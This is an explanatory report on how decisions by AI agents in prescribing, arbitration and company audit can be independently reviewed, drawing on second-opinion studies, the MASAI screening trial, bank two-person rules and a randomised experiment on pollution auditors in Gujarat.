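# Independent Review of AI Systems That Make High-Stakes Decisions in Medicine, Law and Finance

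## What independent review is and what AI agents now decide

Independent review is any check on a decision by someone who did not make it and who gains nothing if it stands. Medicine, law and finance all depend on it, largely because the people harmed by a bad decision in these fields can seldom recognise one. A patient cannot tell whether a biopsy slide shows cancer, and a shareholder cannot practically go through a company's ledgers. The professions therefore arrange for another qualified person to check the decision before an operation, after a run of bad outcomes, when the accounts close each year, or when the losing side appeals.

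Since late 2025, some of these decisions have started to move to AI systems. One system in Utah determines whether a patient's prescription should continue. Another drafts awards in American construction disputes, and the largest accounting firms are building AI into the software they use to audit companies. The older review arrangements were developed for human professionals, who work at a human pace, differ from one another and change slowly. Little of this is true of software, so anyone who designs a check on it has to reconsider what to check, when, and who should do it.

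### Four forms of review

A second opinion is a fresh judgement of the same case by another qualified person or system. In peer review, professionals assess the past work of someone in the same profession, usually from a sample of files. (Scientific journals use the term differently, for the vetting of manuscripts before publication.) An audit is a structured examination of records, controls or a whole system against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported opinion. In an appeal, the person affected by a decision asks another body to reconsider it. An appeal concerns a single case, as a second opinion does, but the person who lost chooses the case.

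| Form | What it checks | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | One case | A second pathologist reads a biopsy before the surgeon operates | A company asks another barrister whether its claim would succeed | A bank orders a second valuation of a property before a large loan |
| Peer review | One professional | Surgeons go through a colleague's operations from the past year | Experienced legal aid lawyers grade a sample of another lawyer's closed files | Outside accountants inspect another accountant's finished work |
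| Audit | A whole system, or its records and controls | Outside assessors measure a hospital's stroke care against a national standard | An accountant reports whether a law firm has kept clients' money apart from its own | An auditor gives an opinion on a company's annual accounts |
| Appeal | One case, at the request of the person affected | A patient asks an outside reviewer to overturn an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment | The losing party asks a higher court to reverse a judgment | A customer takes a complaint that the bank rejected to an ombudsman |

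None of these can replace the others. A second opinion may save one patient from needless surgery but reveal almost nothing about the original pathologist's other slides. Peer reviewers can identify a careless surgeon, but too late to help the patients whose files they read. An auditor may find a hospital's procedures sound without judging whether a particular operation was wise. Appeals can miss harmful approvals, because people mostly appeal refusals. A patient who asks for more of a drug that is harming her, and gets it, sees no reason to appeal until she falls ill. A system that approves too much can run for a long time with few appeals.

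### Agents and tools that only advise

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps and takes actions, such as sending a prescription, with little supervision. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, similarly defines an agentic system as one that can pursue a goal across multiple steps without a person instructing it at each one, and that may have some freedom over how it does so.

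A tool that only advises leaves the action to someone else. For example, when software warns a doctor about a drug interaction, the doctor decides whether to write, change or drop the prescription, and the software has no effect if she never looks at the screen. An agent, once started, carries out the action unless a rule or a person stops it. For a borderline product, it helps to ask whether the action would still happen if every person involved did nothing.

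The distinction matters for review because people tend to check less as the software does more. According to the Financial Reporting Council, a person using an ordinary tool prompts each action and reviews it as appropriate, whereas the "human in the loop" for an agent may set the goal and then check only at certain control points. Errors can build up between those points. The Council describes small mistakes that grow as one component of a system passes its work to the next, and instructions that lose part of their meaning as the system repeatedly compresses them to save space. A reviewer who sees only the finished output may not know where it went wrong. Speed is the worry in medicine, where the American Medical Association published a governance framework for clinical agents in October 2026. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) points out that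 a wrong or biased decision by a clinical agent could seriously harm a patient before any clinician can intervene.

### What agents decide now, and who signs

The best-documented medical example is the Utah pilot. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah, however, runs a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials can waive laws for companies with promising technology. In January 2026, the company Doctronic used the sandbox to launch an AI agent that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, calls the agent autonomous.

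The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the agent's steps. The patient verifies her identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The agent matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks a pharmacy database for any newer prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests, and applies clinical guidelines to the answers. If renewal looks appropriate, it sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day refill to the pharmacy. If the case falls outside the guidelines or raises a safety concern, it passes the patient to a doctor, which is called escalation. It may not start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

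The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page states that a licensed practitioner must authorise every request in the pilot's first phase. The pilot was still in that phase in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing doctors are Doctronic's own, so they meet only half of the definition of independent review. They did not make the agent's decision, but Doctronic gains if it stands. The state has begun its own independent review.

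ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports three new Utah pilots in October, covering first prescriptions for acne, more prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne agent, from Nolla Health, is a larger step than a renewal agent because it has no earlier doctor's decision to prescribe the drug to that patient to rely on. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, and KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still look at every case.

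In law, the most developed example is in arbitration, where the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private judge's ruling. The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitrators, offers an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes decided on documents alone. It is available for cases that began after 3 November 2025 if both sides opt in, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The system summarises each side's submissions for the parties to correct, analyses the main issues and drafts a ruling. A human arbitrator then revises the draft and issues the ruling.

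Whether the AI Arbitrator counts as an agent is debatable. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page lists an "Agentic AI" prize among the product's honours but denies that the tool is an autonomous agent. The denial is right if the test is what happens when nobody acts, since no award exists until the arbitrator issues one. But the system does most of the steps leading to the award, and the arbitrator starts from its draft. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator solely responsible for catching the AI's mistakes, but a signature is weak evidence that anyone caught them. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and raises the problem of how anyone could detect such reliance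 in an award with no obvious fabrications.

Finance has the largest numbers, but what its agents do is the least clear. Auditors have always worked from samples because nobody could read every transaction. They pay particular attention to journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's books, because managers can falsify results there. EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal-entry data a year, and the business journalist Christopher Alkan writes that the firm handed part of that work to AI agents in April 2026. EY's Paul Goodhew lists more modest tasks as live: helping to assign work, raise review notes, send requests to clients and answer questions about the audit with references to sources. Agents that gather evidence and prepare working papers were due later in 2026. This evidence does not show that EY's agents already decide which entries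 are suspicious.

Audit firms are nonetheless moving toward wider use of AI agents. EY expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028. KPMG has built them into its Clara platform, and its head of AI for audit, Sebastian Stöckle, describes a shift from analyzing samples to analyzing entire data populations. Deloitte launched an agentic platform, Zora, in 2025, and PwC has promised to use AI throughout the audit process for calendar 2026 audits. At all of these firms, human auditors are still responsible for the audit opinion. Goodhew says professionals decide whether what the AI surfaces is "accurate, relevant and appropriate".

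The audit case is unusual in two ways. First, an audit is already a form of independent review, so an error by the agent weakens a check that investors and lenders rely on, and the agent's supervisor is reviewing a review. Second, supervisors' training is changing. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch professional body for IT auditors, told Alkan that AI is arriving first in the reconciliations and document checks through which junior auditors used to learn the work. Supervisors will increasingly judge AI findings without having done much of the underlying work by hand.

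### How reviewing an agent differs from reviewing a person

The most obvious difference is the volume of decisions. EY uses its platform on about 160,000 audits a year, so 1.4 trillion lines average about 8.75 million per audit. At one line a second, a person would need about 2,430 hours to read a single company's entries, which is more than a year of full-time work. The same could happen in medicine. If a renewal agent made 20,000 decisions a day and doctors spent two minutes checking each one, the checking would take about 667 hours a day. That would fill the working day of 83 doctors and cancel most of the saving that justified the agent.

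High volume also means that a low error rate can produce many mistakes. A doctor who handles 20 renewals a day and gets one in a thousand wrong makes a mistake about every 50 working days. An agent with the same error rate that makes 20,000 decisions a day makes 20 mistakes a day. The two are equally good by the usual standard, error rate, but the agent's mistakes regularly injure patients, and somebody has to find those patients.

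Those mistakes will also resemble one another, because every clinic that uses an agent gets a copy with the same flaws. Doctors trained in different places, with different habits, tend to make mistakes with different patients, and a colleague or a pharmacist often notices. The Financial Reporting Council gives an example from auditing of how such a flaw could arise. An auditor asks an AI tool to assess a company's financial controls one at a time and then combine the results, but doesn't tell it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The overall verdict may then be too favourable. The Council sees the same kind of risk in the standard instructions that a tool's designers write in advance, and a fault there would recur in every audit that used them.

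A reviewer who confirms one error by an agent has reason to search all its past decisions for the same pattern, which would be an odd response to one slip by one doctor. A single correction can also repair every copy of the agent at once. But a second copy is a poor choice of reviewer, because it will probably miss what the first one missed. Identical copies are also not perfectly consistent. The Council lists unexplained inconsistency among the known defects of language models, the text-generating software at the core of most agents, so one correct answer does not guarantee the same answer next time.

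Software also changes after someone has approved it. Peer review of a surgeon's past year is informative because roughly the same surgeon will be operating next year, but a developer can alter an agent overnight. When Doctronic's doctors judged some of the agent's escalations too cautious, the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be sensible, but the tuned agent would differ from the one the doctors reviewed. It would also approve more often, and appeals are least likely to expose mistakes in approvals. Under the draft agreement, amendments to Doctronic's proposal need written approval from the director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, but the agent could start approving more readily without any change to the workflow described in that proposal.

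An agent's behaviour can also change unintentionally. EY tests and certifies its agents before release, then monitors them for "model drift", in which a model's behaviour departs from its original performance. A review result therefore applies to one version of an agent. Reviewers can't tell how much of the earlier evidence still applies unless the records include the version that made each decision.

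### The choices in designing a review

Anyone designing an independent review must first decide which decisions to check, and whether to check them before they take effect (prior review) or afterwards (retrospective review). They must then decide who will review the decisions and who will pay. Human reviewers need working conditions in which they catch errors instead of approving the agent's output by default. If another AI system does some of the reviewing, the designer needs grounds for thinking that it errs on different cases from the agent. The designer also has to decide how many cases to check, and work out what a given rate of agreement between reviewer and agent can prove. There must be a rule for settling disagreements between them, and a way for the people affected to appeal. Checks on single cases will miss some problems, so the plan should include an audit of the whole system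 and its records, and then a test of whether the review itself works. How demanding the review should be depends on whether AI agents ought to face the same scrutiny as the professionals whose decisions they are taking over.

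## Choosing which decisions to review, and when

A designer can have someone check all, some or none of an agent's decisions, and any checks can happen before or after a decision takes effect. Both choices depend on how often the agent is wrong, how much harm a mistake does and how much of that harm a later correction can undo.

### When a review is worth its cost

Prior review pays when:

error probability × chance that the review corrects the error × loss from the error > cost of the review + cost of delay + cost of wrong overrides

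The left side is the loss that review prevents in an average case. On the right, the cost of the review is mostly the reviewer's time, and delay covers any harm done while the decision is on hold, such as a patient running out of tablets. A reviewer overrides a decision by replacing it with another, and the override is wrong when it replaces a good decision with a bad one.

Suppose an agent errs in 1% of cases, reviewers correct 60% of the errors, and an uncorrected error costs $20,000. Prior review then saves 0.01 × 0.6 × $20,000, or $120 per case. Suppose reviewer time costs $30 per case, delay costs $15, and reviewers wrongly override one decision in 1,000, which adds $20 per case. Review then costs $65 and leaves a net gain of $55 per case. If an error cost only $5,000, wrong overrides would add $5 instead of $20, so review would save $30 and cost $50, and the designer would do better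 to skip it.

Retrospective review avoids the delay but can recover only the reversible part of the loss. An insurer can pay a claim it wrongly refused, but a surgeon cannot restore an organ removed because of a mistaken diagnosis. If half of the $20,000 loss is irreversible, the same review done afterwards saves $60 per case instead of $120.

| | Loss prevented | Reviewer's time | Delay | Wrong overrides | Net gain per case |
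|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | $120 | $30 | $15 | $20 | $55 |
| Retrospective review, loss fully reversible | $120 | $30 | $0 | $20 | $70 |
| Retrospective review, half the loss irreversible | $60 | $30 | $0 | $20 | $10 |

If the two kinds of review are otherwise equal, prior review is better when the irreversible part of the loss it prevents exceeds the cost of delay. In this example, the loss is $120 and the delay costs $15, so prior review is better when more than an eighth of the loss is irreversible.

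Wrong overrides deserve more attention than they usually get. A reviewer has to be more accurate when the agent is more accurate, because more of the decisions under review are already right. When an agent is right 99% of the time, its reviewer sees 99 good decisions for every bad one. If a wrong override costs as much as an error by the agent, overturning only 0.6% of the good decisions cancels the whole $120.

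### What second opinions find

Applying the rule requires an error rate, and studies of second opinions in medicine have reported some high ones. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) compared the referral and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care practices had referred to the Mayo Clinic in 2009 and 2010. The two diagnoses matched in 12% of cases. In 66% the final diagnosis was a better-defined version of the first, and in 21% it was distinctly different.

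The 21% error rate comes from referred patients, and primary care clinicians tend to refer the patients who puzzle them. According to the Mayo Clinic's account, the sample consisted of every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, plus an equal number chosen at random from those referred by physicians. The far larger number of patients with a plain case of high blood pressure or a sore throat had no chance of selection. At a 21% error rate, the review in the example would save $2,520 per case, and almost any check would be worth buying, but that rate describes referrals rather than all patients. The 66% is also easy to misread as a rate of mistakes, since a family doctor who writes "abdominal pain, cause unclear" and sends the patient to a specialist has arguably made no mistake.

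Patients who seek a second opinion on their own initiative are also a selected group. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a systematic review, cites studies in which the second doctor changed the diagnosis in 13% to 15% of cases.

Some hospitals re-read the slides of every patient referred to them for treatment, which gives a better idea of the yield when cases aren't chosen for being doubtful. *Outside Case Review of Surgical Pathology for Referred Patients* (Swapp, Aubry and colleagues, 2012) reports 457 major disagreements in 71,811 such cases at the Mayo Clinic (0.6%), meaning changes of diagnosis that substantially affected the patient's care. *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* (1999) reports 86 changed diagnoses in 6,171 cases at Johns Hopkins (1.4%). These patients were probably sicker than average, since they had been referred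 to large hospitals. For general pathology work, *Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies* cites a rate of 0.29% from blind review, in which the second pathologist does not know the first diagnosis.

The Mayo referral figure is about seventy times the last one. Some of that gap comes from definitions. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* describes a literature review of 116 studies, which had a median major discrepancy rate of 5.9% and 81 different definitions of a major or significant discrepancy. A designer who takes an error rate from another study should find out who chose the cases and what counted as an error. Measuring the rate on a random sample of the AI agent's own decisions is safer.

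A disagreement may also be the reviewer's mistake. Swapp and colleagues had later tissue samples for 86 of the patients whose diagnosis their pathologists had changed. The new diagnosis matched the later tissue in 73 cases and differed from it in 13, or 15%. If that share held for all the major disagreements, the reviewers gave a wrong new diagnosis in about one case in 1,000, which is the rate assumed in the worked example. (The first pathologist was not necessarily right in those 13 cases, since both could have been wrong.)

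The evidence is weakest on how review affects patients. The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015) recommends case review because studies consistently find that it detects errors. But it rates the evidence as low quality, because few of the studies followed patients to see how the errors affected them. The loss term in the rule is therefore usually a guess, even in pathology, where researchers have studied second opinions for decades.

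### Selecting the cases most likely to be wrong

Since most decisions are right, reviewers who check every one spend most of their time on cases that need no correction. Pathology departments rarely review every case. *Surgical Pathology Case Reviews Before Sign-Out*, a survey of 45 laboratories, found that the median laboratory had a second pathologist look at 8.2% of cases before releasing the report.

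Choosing those cases well makes a large difference. *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors*, from AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, describes an institution that tried both methods. Its pathologists first re-read nearly 7,500 randomly selected cases over five years and found 27 major errors, or 0.4%. They then re-read 380 consecutive cases from five subspecialties known for difficult diagnoses and found 12 major errors, or 3.2%. Finding each major error took about 278 readings with random review and about 32 with focused review. In the cost rule, the error probability rises eightfold for the same reviewer's time.

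Reviewers of an AI agent have to check some routine approvals chosen at random, because reviewing only the cases it escalated or refused can miss errors in the rest. Pathology reviews can have the same gap. Many departments re-read all their cancer diagnoses, because a false one leads to surgery or chemotherapy. But Raouf Nakhleh, who co-chaired the panel behind the College's guideline, told Paxton (2015) that up to 70% of interpretive errors are lesions that the first pathologist missed. A department that re-reads only its positive cases will never find those. An agent's own uncertainty is a useful signal for choosing cases, but it cannot reveal errors that the agent makes confidently.

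The United States uses targeted prior review on a very large scale for disability benefits. State offices decide who qualifies, and federal law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of their approvals of adult claims before the decisions take effect. The agency's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026) explains that a predictive model identifies the decisions most likely to be incorrect and draws a random sample from them. The agency has targeted its reviews since 1991, as Congress's auditors at the GAO had recommended in *Social Security*.

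The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* reports that the agency spent $74 million on about 358,000 reviews in fiscal year 2024, or roughly $206 each, including the cost of appeals. Reviewers changed only 1.6% of the decisions, but the agency expects to save $919 million, or about $12 for every dollar spent. The return is high because each reversal that stands saves the government about $290,000 over the claimant's lifetime. For claims that involve only Supplemental Security Income, a smaller benefit for people with little money, the return falls to about $3 per dollar.

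This calculation leaves out some losses, though. Of about 5,700 reversals, the agency expects only 3,200 to survive appeal, so roughly 2,500 people will get their benefits after a longer wait. Some will win because they bring new evidence, but in other cases the reversal was presumably wrong. The agency counts what it spends on processing their appeals but not what they lose by waiting. It also has no legal duty to review refusals in the same way, although it chooses to check some. A wrongful refusal saves the government money, so it counts as a gain in an account of federal savings. An insurer that used the cost rule to design checks on its own claims agent would overlook the same kind of harm unless it counted the patient's losses as well as its own.

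### Checking before or after the decision takes effect

Pathology is a good candidate for prior review because review adds little delay and errors can cause permanent harm. *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (1995) describes a department where a second pathologist read all 2,694 diagnostic biopsies over six months before the reports went out. The reviewers found 32 major errors, or 1.2%. The average wait for a biopsy result rose by less than an hour and a half, from 1.44 to 1.50 days. The reviewing took four hours a day, or about 16 hours of a pathologist's time for each major error, assuming about 125 working days. An earlier retrospective review in the same department had found major errors at a similar rate, in 8 of 480 cases, but after the doctors already had the reports.

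A review needs to finish before the irreversible step, which often comes later than the decision. Nakhleh told Paxton that a review after the report goes out is still timely if the patient has not yet been treated. A designer can use this delay or create one. For example, an agent might decide on a payment at once but hold it overnight, which gives a reviewer time to stop it without slowing the rest of the work.

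Sometimes a reviewer who checks a decision later knows more. *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* (Anderson, Watson and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways for pharmacists to check prescriptions for powerful antibiotics at four hospitals in North Carolina. The researchers had planned to require approval before the first dose, but hospital leaders considered this unworkable, largely because they thought doctors would not accept it. Instead, pharmacists at each hospital spent six months reviewing prescriptions soon after the first dose and another six months reviewing them about three days into treatment.

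Pharmacists judged 20% of the prescriptions inappropriate at the earlier review and 41% at the later one. Laboratory cultures were available for 28% of patients at the earlier review and 53% by the third day. A broad antibiotic can be sensible at first but unnecessary once the laboratory has identified the infection. Pharmacists at the later review were partly considering whether the treatment should continue, so the figures don't show that early review missed half of the mistakes. For decisions that continue over time, such as repeat prescriptions, it makes sense to review both whether the original decision was appropriate and whether it should still stand.

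The rule also leaves out the possibility that people who find a review annoying will change their decisions to avoid it. In a survey from the trial, 31% of the doctors who answered admitted choosing a different antibiotic at least once to avoid dealing with the pharmacist. A company might similarly redefine what its agent does so that fewer actions need approval.

For AI agents, speed strengthens the case for prior review. Hughes (2026), an AI product manager, argues in the opinion piece *Healthcare AI Governance* that controls on an agent should depend on whether its actions are reversible and how far they spread before a person sees them. The spread matters because an agent can make so many decisions. At 20,000 decisions a day and a 1% error rate, 1,400 mistakes would build up between weekly reviews. Retrospective review of an agent therefore has to be quick, and a new or altered agent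 should start under prior review. It can move to a lighter check later if it performs well, as Utah's prescription pilot allows in three phases.

### One reader or two in breast screening

The best evidence on selective review comes from MASAI, a large randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. In Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, which is expensive given that well under 1% of the women screened have cancer. MASAI tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

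*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

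The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the workload figure from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The numbers of cancers found at screening are calculated from the published rates.

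| | AI-supported screening | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline |

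AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, and it required a little over half the reading. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but it does not establish that it is better.

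The size of the gain for patients is also uncertain. Radiologists in the AI group found about 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment later. But some of the cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so an extra detection does not always count as a prevented loss under the cost rule.

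MASAI strongly supports letting software decide where a second human reader is most useful. It does not show that a second reader is unnecessary for low-risk women who are screened without AI, because in the trial the software also helped the one radiologist who read low-risk women's mammograms. It provides little evidence about dropping human review of an agent's decisions altogether, since the software never cleared a woman by itself.

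### Two-person rules

Banks often require one employee, the "maker", to enter a payment and another, the "checker", to approve it before the money moves. The cost rule explains this practice, because a large payment to an outsider can be very hard to recover and the check takes minutes.

Two errors at Citigroup show how such a rule can fail. In April 2024 the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted. According to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), no funds left the bank, and it reversed the transaction within hours. The retrospective check caught the error that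 the prior check missed, perhaps because the third employee was looking at different information.

In 2020 Citibank was supposed to send interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them the full principal of the loan. JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed* quotes the court's description of the bank's "six-eye" procedure, which required a maker, a checker and a senior approver. Adding a third person did not help, because all three wrongly believed that ticking one box in the payment software would hold back the principal, when they needed to tick three. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but others kept more than $500 million. Choate's *Federal appeals court rules Citibank entitled to recover $500M erroneous payment* recounts that the bank lost in court in 2021 and won on appeal in September 2022.

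These two cases became news because the checks failed, so they cannot tell us how many mistaken payments such rules stop each day.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although these are the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

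The requirement is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of high-risk systems, which includes biometrics.

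## Choosing and paying the reviewer

A reviewer who relies on the decision-maker for work has a reason to agree with its decisions. Without ever asking for a false report, a company can keep hiring reviewers who approve and drop those who object, and after a few years the lenient ones will have most of the business. The bias can also be unintentional. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

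Credit ratings offer some evidence, because different people sometimes judge the same debt. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercial team that issued them. The gap between the two teams' ratings predicted later downgrades. Another study compared an agency that charges the companies it rates with one that charges investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency that charges companies seemed to have more business at stake.

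Teams and agencies can differ in many ways besides who pays them, so isolating the effect of that arrangement requires assigning it at random. The four economists did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the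 most common kind in the study. At the price plants reported paying, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
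- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

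The other plants kept the usual system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of those plants, without telling the auditors beforehand that they might. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates for all pollutants combined.

| Readings above the legal limit | Usual system: the plant chooses and pays | New system: random assignment, central pool, re-checks |
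|---|---|---|
| In the auditors' reports | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| In the re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Auditors in the usual system reported about 35 violations for every 100 that the engineers found. Under the new system they reported about 86.

The false reports clustered just below the limit. For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, auditors in the usual system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% over it. In the re-checks, engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the engineers found, perhaps because writing down a number just below the limit is cheaper than measuring. Anyone who oversees reviewers of an AI agent could look for the same clustering. If a contract allows an error rate of 1% and reviewers keep reporting 0.9%, somebody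 should re-check their cases.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. A given firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come from using more honest people.

The plants then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings. Capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

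Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because the regulator mostly reserved serious penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant was ten times over. Accurate review seems to have changed behaviour mainly where plants risked a serious penalty.

### What the experiment can credit

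The experiment shows that the changes worked as a package. It doesn't show how much random assignment, central payment and re-checks each contributed, because every plant in the new system got all three from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately.

The evidence on the accuracy bonus is somewhat better, because the bonus started a year later. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new system but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time. Re-checks may also matter by themselves, though the evidence is tentative. In the usual system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently had a re-check.

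The parts also seem to depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor can benefit from a reputation for leniency even when there are re-checks. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one part of the package would work without the others.

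The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system, and the researchers suspect that these included especially dirty plants in the usual system. The operator of an AI agent could similarly avoid scrutiny by leaving cases out of the records it hands over, so the reviewer needs to draw cases from a complete log.

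A state that licensed several prescription agents could copy the whole Gujarat scheme. It could charge each company a fee per renewal, use the fees to pay reviewing doctors, and assign the doctors to companies at random. A second group of doctors could re-read a fifth of the files, which would add about a fifth to the cost of reviewing. Assignments might need to last longer than in Gujarat, because reviewers need time to learn how an agent works. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors learning a client's books.

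### How company audit tries to secure independence

Companies pay their own auditors, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but lawmakers have tried to limit how companies can use the power this gives them. Many current US rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron filed for bankruptcy that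 December.

The Act bars auditors from selling several services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial information systems. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must each hand over to another partner after five years. A committee of directors independent of management appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The Act also created a national body to oversee and inspect audit firms.

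These rules address much, but not all, of what went wrong at Enron. The limit on other services would have removed a large part of the $27 million, but Andersen would still have had a $25 million audit to lose. Having an audit committee was clearly not enough, since Enron already had one, chaired by a former accounting professor. The Act gave such committees direct responsibility for hiring and paying the auditor, which makes it harder for managers to threaten an auditor who objects. Partner rotation brings in someone new to examine the accounts, but the new partner works for the same firm and has the same reason to keep the client.

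A stronger rule would make companies change audit firms at set intervals. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, testified in favour of such a rule, but Congress did not adopt one. Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms suggests that rotation is a weak safeguard if the client still chooses the next firm.

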